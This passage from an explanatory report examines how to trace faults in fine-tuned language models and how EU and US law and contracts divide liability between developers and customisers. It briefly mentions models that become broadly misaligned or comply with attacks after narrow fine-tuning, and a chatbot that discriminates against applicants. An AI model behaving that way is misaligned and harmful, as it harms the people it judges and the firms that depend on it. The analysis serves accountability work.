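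The insurer could combine the two approaches. It could rank its past decisions by their similarity to the chatbot's discriminatory refusals, remove the most similar 5%, fine-tune again, and repeat the test with pairs of applicants. It should also fine-tune and test a second copy with a random 5% removed instead. If discrimination falls sharply only in the first copy, the decisions removed from its training data were at least part of the cause.

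### Who has the necessary access

| Method | What it needs | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Stage attribution | Gradients and optimiser states saved during training | Whoever ran the training, if it planned ahead |
| Probe-based attribution | The preference data and the model from just before that training | The developer |
| Representation gradient tracing | The fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned weights | A customiser that fine-tuned an open-weight model |
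| Retraining as a check | The data, the starting model, the training code and enough computing power | Whoever ran the training |

Outsiders can rarely investigate how a developer trained its model. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because, they say, no other recent and competitive open models come with their training data and intermediate versions. An open-weight licence alone doesn't help much, since it gives customisers the finished weights but not the training data.

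When a customiser fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, the customiser has the training examples and the developer has the weights, so neither can trace a fault alone. The developer may already have a copy of the uploaded examples and could run the analysis for the customiser, but it would then be investigating a dispute in which it has a stake.

### When the base model is no longer available

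Even a simple rerun is impossible if the base model is no longer available. Developers retire hosted models to free computing capacity for new ones, and according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of Make's automation software that all requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 would return errors after that date. It recommended replacing Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

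A replacement model can keep a product running, but testing it doesn't show how the old model behaved. If a product built on Sonnet 4 caused harm in May and the dispute began in July, a rerun on Sonnet 4.6 would test a different model. A clean result might only mean that the newer model lacks a fault the older one had, and a failure wouldn't show that the older model had failed too.

Model names can also mislead. Developers often offer a dated version, which should stay fixed, and a general name that can later point to a newer version. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether it was safe to move from a dated version of GPT-5 mini to the general name. Using the general name may be convenient for a product, but a firm that recorded only that name may not know which model produced an output. Dated versions don't stay available for long. The thread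 lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, 16 months later.

A developer can retire a model without deleting it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives 5 January 2026 as the model's retirement date and repeats Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights. In its developer documentation, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies, and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again one day. Until then, rerunning a test on a retired model may be technically possible, but a customer needs the developer's cooperation to do it.

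A customiser can protect itself by running its tests on the base model before release and keeping the transcripts. When it learns that the base model will be retired, it should also rerun every unresolved incident while that model is still available. These steps won't help with kinds of failure that nobody has noticed yet. To test for those after the retirement, someone has to keep the model itself.

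### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

If a developer later offers access to "the same" model, the customiser needs a way to confirm that it is the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical problem. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy and to the developer's interface, collects several answers from each, and checks whether both sets could have come from one model.

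Their test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Let k be the similarity of two answers to the same prompt, for example the share of positions at which they have the same character. The tester calculates

D = (average k within the trusted answers) + (average k within the new answers) − 2 × (average k between the two sets).

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, and D is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.40 within the trusted answers, 0.42 within the new ones and 0.35 between the sets, D is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.12. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles each prompt's answers between the two sets many times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a D at least as large as the original, the interfaces probably differ.

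Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models, whose weights Meta had published, and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those produced by the original weights. Later methods cost less or track changes over time. The next-word probabilities used in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* provide more information per request than finished text, but some interfaces don't return them.

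A customiser that stores 50 answers to each of 100 varied prompts on the day of release can use them as the trusted answers in the comparison years later, even if it never had the weights. It has to record the settings as well, because a new temperature or a hidden system prompt would also make the answers differ.

Like the test by Richter and colleagues, this one can miss a change that affects only rare prompts, and a positive result doesn't show that the change matters. The new interface might format lists differently but treat applicants exactly as before. Investigators can use the identity test to judge whether a rerun is worth doing, but they still have to measure the failure rate on the relevant inputs.

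### A repository of reference versions

Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository in which developers would deposit unmodified copies of their models, whereas the EU's existing register for high-risk AI systems contains only descriptive information. After a harmful output, investigators could run the deposited copy to check whether the original model has the same fault. They could not use the repository to trace the fault to the developer's training examples, because developers would not have to upload their training data, which Hacker and Holweg consider too large and sensitive.

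To encourage deposits, they suggest a legal presumption against a developer that hasn't made one. In a dispute about harm, a court would presume that the developer's product was defective or that the developer was at fault, depending on the type of claim. The developer would then have to show that its base model doesn't produce the harmful output. Hacker and Holweg think this would need new legislation, because courts are unlikely to infer such a presumption merely from the existence of a voluntary repository. (The presumptions that already exist in law are a matter for the next section.)

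A developer could rebut the presumption without publishing its model, either by providing documentation that others can verify or by presenting its evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. Hacker and Holweg therefore argue, correctly, that their proposal would not force disclosure in practice. But a developer that had deleted the model would find it hard to produce convincing evidence, so the presumption would in effect press developers to preserve their models. That seems reasonable, because nobody else can preserve a closed model.

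#### Cost and security

Storing a model costs little. Hacker and Holweg put the size of a model at gigabytes to terabytes, depending on the numerical precision of its weights. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which would cost about $40 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Running it costs more, because the weights alone would fill 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips would cost about $63 an hour at the hourly rate of $2.50 per chip that Xiao and Aranguri assumed. A test lasting several hours would still cost far less than most lawsuits. Keeping old software and hardware working for a decade could be harder than paying for storage and chips.

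Security is a much stronger objection. A repository holding the weights of many leading closed models would be a very attractive target for thieves, who could fine-tune away the safeguards and use the models without any provider's oversight. The weights are also among a developer's most valuable trade secrets. A developer might reasonably refuse to deposit them, and it would be odd to presume from that refusal that its model is defective.

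A safer arrangement would leave the weights with the developer and deposit only a cryptographic hash, a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight would change the hash, so after an incident the third party could use it to check that the preserved file hasn't changed since the deposit. The third party could then watch the developer load the file on an isolated machine and compare the model's answers with those the customiser stored at release. Matching answers would help show that this is the model customers used. The third party would report the failure counts without taking a copy of the weights.

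The third party should also choose the inputs and the number of runs. Otherwise, a developer could rebut the presumption by running 100 trials without seeing a fault that occurs 0.3% of the time, or by testing a request without the harmless instruction needed to trigger the fault. The repository matters less for open-weight models, because anyone can save a copy on the day of release. A presumption against small developers who publish their weights but never register them would add work without preserving much extra evidence.

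### Keeping the rest of the system

An exact copy of the base model can't reproduce a failure caused by something outside the model. To investigate the "MechaHitler" incident, outsiders would have needed the code that assembled Grok's instructions. In the factory case, they would need the manual page as it was when the assistant retrieved it, since someone may have corrected it afterwards.

Hacker and Holweg propose a register of modified models, but it would list only each model's main features, which isn't enough to run the model again. For each output that might matter later, the customiser would need to save the output, any fine-tuned weights, and everything else that must stay the same for a fair rerun, including the conversation, retrieved passages, settings and filters.

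At 50 kilobytes per conversation, 100,000 conversations would take up only 5 gigabytes. But they may contain medical details, customers' addresses or business secrets, so keeping everything indefinitely would be risky. A firm could delete routine conversations after a fixed period and keep those that led to a complaint or a serious decision, with access limited to a few people. It can also store each version of a manual once and record only which passage the assistant used.

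Tool results need particular care because they can't always be recovered. If an agent checked a customer's balance before making a payment, it would see a different balance if rerun a month later and might make a different choice. Investigators can replay the saved result to both models as long as the models take the same steps. If the base model requests something the customised model never did, the record won't contain a result and investigators will have to simulate one.

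## What do law and contracts ask of each party?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, but requires customisers to test their products only for certain uses. Liability law fills part of this gap by making firms pay for some of the harm that a test might have prevented. Contracts determine how much of that cost one firm passes to the other.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

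Under Article 53 of the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model (usually its developer) has to write two sets of documents. One is for the authorities, on request, and must include the results of the model's evaluation. The other is for firms that build the model into their own systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what this second set should include:

- the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses
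- technical specifications
- instructions for integrating the model
- information about the training, testing and validation data

The Commission's list doesn't include test results, or the settings and item-level scores a customiser would need to repeat a test. A customiser could still argue that it needs the results, because the documents are supposed to help customisers understand the model's capabilities and limitations.

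Customisers of open models may be entitled to even less. A developer that releases a model's weights under a genuinely free and open-source licence doesn't have to write either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. This exemption covers many of the small models that firms find easiest to fine-tune.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties resemble the developer's half of bifurcated testing, but they concern large-scale harm, such as harm to public health or security. Hacker and Holweg point out that such tests aren't well suited to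 finding an out-of-date manual in a factory's assistant.

The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and how they changed their practices afterwards. He also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results independently.

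### When a customiser takes on a provider's duties

The EU AI Act separates models from systems. A system is what people use, such as a chatbot with its interface, and it usually contains a model. Most customisers provide a system, which brings few duties unless the system is "high-risk". Hacker and Holweg find six ways a firm that starts as a user can become a provider.

| What the firm does | What it becomes the provider of |
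|---|---|
| Builds a model into a system | The system |
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system | The high-risk system |
| Puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model | The model, by analogy |
| Uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job candidates with ChatGPT | A high-risk system |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | The high-risk system |
| Modifies a general-purpose model | The modified model, if the change is big enough |

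The analogy in the third row is doubtful. Hacker and Holweg think a firm offering its staff "PromptCompany-GPT" would become the model's provider, and it could avoid this by choosing a name like "UnicornGPT". But the Act defines a model's provider as someone who develops the model or has it developed, and a firm that only changes the name has done neither.

High-risk status matters most to customisers, because it brings duties to manage risks and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Screening job candidates and assessing people for life or health insurance are high-risk, but assessing them for car insurance isn't. The Act therefore requires the car insurer's chatbot to tell applicants they are dealing with AI, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the chatbot discriminates.

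Even firms with high-risk systems have time to comply. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. From December 2027, some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

The rules on changing roles, in Article 25, are still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July, and *Article 25* now differs from the 2024 text. Before the vote, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement among parliamentary officials to make general-purpose model providers cooperate with firms further down the chain, with penalties for those that don't. That would help customisers a lot, but the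 report predates adoption and doesn't show what the final text says. A firm should check the consolidated text before relying on this duty. In June the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### The one-third threshold

The Act gives no test for the sixth route, changes to a general-purpose model. A recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) suggests only that a firm's duties should be limited to its own modification. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test, under which a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third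 of the computing power used to train the original.

A small fine-tune is nowhere near that. The computing power needed to train a language model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. Its training used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it once on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, which is 1.7 million times too little. N is the same in both calculations, so the customiser would need a third as much data as the developer used, or about 10 billion such examples.

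If a customiser can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. This fallback can be much stricter. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the systemic-risk line, it is about 90 times lower than the threshold for a customiser that knows the figure.

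The European Commission (2025) expects a model modified with that much computing power to change significantly. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply that a model modified with less will stay much the same, and the experiments with insecure code and bad advice show that it may not. Because the criterion is only indicative, a regulator could in principle treat a small fine-tune as significant if it raised systemic risk. However, the Commission's FAQ says firms become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

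The Commission notes that control of the weights may matter in deciding which firm has modified a model. A customer that fine-tunes on a developer's servers, uploading examples but never receiving the weights, might therefore not be the modifier.

### Adding a scan for consequences

Hacker and Holweg, responding to an April 2025 draft of the guidelines, would keep the threshold but also have the customiser assess who its change could affect and how badly. If this "consequence scan" showed a major new risk, the customiser would become a provider however little computing power it had used.

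| Customiser's change | One-third threshold | Hacker and Holweg's test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on an insurer's biased decisions | Far below | Significant |
| Standing instructions to produce hate speech | Doesn't apply, as there is no training | Significant |
| Retrieval from out-of-date machine manuals | Doesn't apply | Not significant; tort law deals with it |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code | Far below | Depends on what the scan finds |

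Their test handles the first two cases much better than the threshold does. The last case is harder, because someone who scanned the training examples might notice the security flaws but would have had no reason in 2024 to predict broad misalignment. A scan is even less likely to catch subtly wrong advice.

Hacker and Holweg considered a stricter rule, under which every fine-tune counts as substantial until thorough tests show that the risks haven't materially changed, but thought it too heavy a burden for small firms. A less burdensome compromise would be to include a short test in the scan. Almost any firm that can fine-tune a model can ask it the 44 questions from the experiments on emergent misalignment.

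A customiser that became a provider would have to meet Article 53's duties: document its modification, including how it tested the result, follow a copyright policy and summarise its training data. It would have to carry out Article 55's safety evaluations only if the model posed systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on all the Article 55 duties. If that rule were combined with Hacker and Holweg's lower threshold for provider status, a car insurer with biased records could have to run tests for biological weapons. Hacker and Holweg avoid this by applying Article 55 only when the change affects systemic risk.

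For future legislation, they prefer something in between. A customiser that made a substantial change would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change, while one that made a minor change would only scan for consequences and keep records. This would come closer to requiring the customiser's test than the current rules for models do.

### Product liability in the EU

The revised Product Liability Directive applies after someone has been hurt. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. The injured person must prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

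The Directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for business, and the loss of data that isn't used for business. A worker crushed by a hydraulic press after bad advice from the maintenance assistant could claim under it, but an applicant whom the insurance chatbot rejected because of her ethnic origin would have to rely on national tort law or anti-discrimination law. The Directive therefore doesn't cover Hacker and Holweg's main example for their rule of attribution.

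In a claim, the base model may be either a product that the customiser has modified or a component of a new product that the customiser has made. Hacker and Holweg concentrate on the first case. They write that a customiser is liable only if it counts as a manufacturer, which they treat as depending on whether it has substantially modified the model. But a firm that develops an application and sells it under its own name is the application's manufacturer even if it never changed the model's weights.

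| Firm | When it can be liable | A defence open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the finished product | The product is defective | The defect probably wasn't there at release (this fails if the firm's own later software update caused it) |
| Maker of a component, such as the base model | The component is defective and makes the whole product defective | The defect comes from the product's design, or from instructions the product's maker gave |
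| Firm that substantially modifies a product and supplies it again | The modified product is defective | The defect is in a part it didn't change |

The last defence is easier to apply to a car with new brakes than to a fine-tuned language model, because fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to the training examples and nobody can point to the part that stayed the same. In practice, the customiser would have to show that the base model fails in the same way by rerunning the test on both models.

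Whether a modification is "substantial" depends on product safety law. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition should apply, so that a new provider under the Act is always a new manufacturer under the Directive, but no court has to follow them. The Commission also states that its guidelines apply only to the AI Act. A customiser that uses well under one third of the original computing power could therefore still face a claim for damages.

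The Directive makes some claims easier to prove. If an injured worker presents a plausible case, a court can order a firm to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the firm refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult for the worker to prove, the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the worker shows that whichever is presumed is likely. Hacker and Holweg call this a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof, which is a little strong because the worker still has to show likelihood and the firm can rebut every presumption.

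These rules give both firms a reason to keep their test records. The worker can claim the full amount from any liable firm, and the firms must then divide the cost among themselves. A customiser with no transcripts from the base model will find it hard to show that the developer should contribute. The Directive generally allows claims for ten years after a product's release, and a substantial modification restarts this period, but a hosted model may no longer be available after 16 months.

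A directive isn't normally enforceable against a private company until a country has put it into national law. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to do so. An injured person needs to check whether the country has passed its law, when it took effect, and whether it lets firms escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. Older products stay under the old rules, which could complicate a claim about a chatbot launched in 2027 on a model released in September 2026. The developer might argue that its component was released too early for the new law to apply.

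### Does a clean base model clear its developer?

If the base model almost never gives the harmful output over thousands of trials in the rerun, Hacker and Holweg's rule makes only the customiser liable. This is a reasonable starting point, but their article contains several exceptions.

Hacker and Holweg accept that a developer may be liable for failing to give adequate instructions or warn about known limitations. A developer might know from its own experiments that fine-tuning on harmless data makes its model comply with most attacks. If it didn't warn customers, its clean test result from before fine-tuning would be a weak defence against one who had fine-tuned the model exactly as the manual suggested.

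Another is foreseeable alteration or misuse. Hacker and Holweg cite an Ohio case, *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, in which the court accepted that failing to design against foreseeable misuse can itself be a defect. Developers sell models for others to adapt, so they can hardly claim that adaptation was unforeseeable. How much they can foresee about a particular change is less clear. A developer in 2026 should know that training a model on bad advice in a narrow area can cause broad misalignment, but may have no way of knowing that one insurer's records are biased.

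A developer can also become responsible by ignoring complaints. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box once it had been told about them. The wife of a former German president brought a related case after the search engine completed her name with "prostitute". Hacker and Holweg expect courts to treat language models similarly. If so, a developer that had received the same complaint from ten customers would be in a weaker legal position than its test results suggest.

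Their conclusion that the developer isn't liable in most of their examples depends on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that the developer has no control over the modified model and has instructed users adequately. This assumption fits a downloaded model but poorly fits one that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can add filters, monitor use and withdraw access.

Conversely, a base model that sometimes fails isn't necessarily defective, because the legal test is how much safety people are entitled to expect. A 0.3% error rate may be acceptable if the developer has disclosed it and advised customers to have a person check each decision.

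Discrimination law is stricter, since a firm can be liable even if it wasn't careless. The European directives don't explain how to apply this to a chain of AI companies. Hacker and Holweg propose that, once someone has substantially modified a model, the original developer should be liable only if the original model discriminates in the same or a very similar way. In that case, they would let the customiser and deployer recover from the developer everything they had paid. This seems too generous to a customiser that made the discrimination eight times as common.

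### Two American approaches

The best-known American case about one company's model in another company's product ended without a trial. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it took a substantial part in integrating its model into the app.

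At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, so she didn't find that Google had done this or that its model was defective. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. The ruling still suggests that a developer that helps design a customer's product is more exposed to liability than one that only sells access to a general model, even if both models pass the same tests.

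The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wants states to go much further. Tsalidis, in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, offers them a model bill under which a powerful AI model is a product and its developer the manufacturer. It was published in July 2026 and isn't law. The developer could escape this role only by proving two things:

- Someone else changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way that the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen.
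- That change was the proximate (legally sufficient) cause of the harm.

Routine fine-tuning, prompts and retrieval never count as such a change, and neither do modifications that the developer should have known its release would enable. A clean rerun would therefore help with the second point but not the first. If a customer fine-tuned a model on a few thousand ordinary examples and it became dangerous, the developer would still be the manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg's rule would give the opposite result.

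The customiser could still be liable under the bill. If the model is defective, developers, distributors and deployers would each be liable for the whole harm to the extent that they proximately caused it, and could then recover from one another according to their contributions. In deciding whether the model is defective, a court would consider whether the developer tested it for its foreseeable high-risk uses, and whether it tested again after material fine-tuning. Developers would have to keep their records for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

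The bill deals well with a developer that knows its model is fragile and doesn't disclose it. Its weak point is the exception for modifications that a release makes possible. A developer that publishes a model's weights knows that people can change almost anything, so the defence might never succeed for an open model. A small group that released weights for research could still count as the manufacturer of a product that a much larger company had ruined.

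### What contracts can settle

Developers already use contracts to pass testing on to their customers. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms, for instance, made business customers responsible for judging whether the model's outputs were appropriate for their use, including whether a person should review them. This matches the customiser's half of bifurcated testing, but such a clause doesn't give customers the information they need to do that testing.

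Tsalidis's bill includes a finding that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to firms with little ability to test the underlying model. It would void any promise to cover a developer's liability under the bill. European law is less restrictive. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what an injured person may claim under the Directive, but firms can generally agree, within the limits of national law, who bears the final cost.

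A customiser with any bargaining power should therefore negotiate more than a low price. The contract could require both firms to exchange version details, change notices and failure reports, and could give the customiser access to the base model for tests after its retirement. It could also set the terms of any comparison and name a neutral party to run it. These terms are a small burden before an accident, and the firms are unlikely to agree on them afterwards. A small business that accepts standard terms with a click won't get any of this, which is one argument for putting the basic duties into law.

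### Should customisers have direct duties?

Williams and colleagues write that the EU and UK could regulate customisers directly, make developers responsible for limiting the risks of later changes, or rely on voluntary guidance and clearer tort law.

One argument for putting duties directly on customisers is that, if the law binds only developers, a customiser can undo the safety measures the law required, and no one has to test the result. Developers can't close this loophole alone because they can't predict every modification. A duty on customisers would also let a regulator act before anyone is hurt. This matters most for harms like discrimination, where a victim may never learn that she was treated differently and so may never sue.

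The objections to regulating customisers are largely practical. Customisers range from individuals to large corporations, so a single set of duties would suit few of them. They are also numerous and spread around the world, so a regulator could check only a fraction. Compliance costs small firms proportionately more, and some customisers couldn't comply in any useful way because they lack access to the model or information about it.

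Regulating developers instead also has drawbacks. A developer held responsible for every modification might forbid most of them, including useful ones. If its restrictions failed, the regulator might have no power over the firm that caused the problem. Voluntary guidance avoids both drawbacks but may not influence the firms that most need to change.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for developers and customisers, and including the risks of modification in any rules for developers. They would add duties for customisers only where customisers could still raise risk unacceptably. These duties might include testing the modified model for dangerous new capabilities and reporting incidents. This order makes sense for extreme risks, where a few powerful models matter most and their developers have the experts. It also avoids the danger Laufer and colleagues identified, that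 a rule binding only customisers would let developers do less.

This argument is less convincing for ordinary harms. No safeguard in the base model would have revealed to the factory that its manual was wrong, and an insurer can test its chatbot with a thousand pairs of applications without access to the weights. For products that make important decisions about people, a duty to test before release would be fairly cheap and would fall on the firm best placed to do the testing. The AI Act already takes this approach to high-risk uses, and the simplest reform may be to add car insurance to its list of them.
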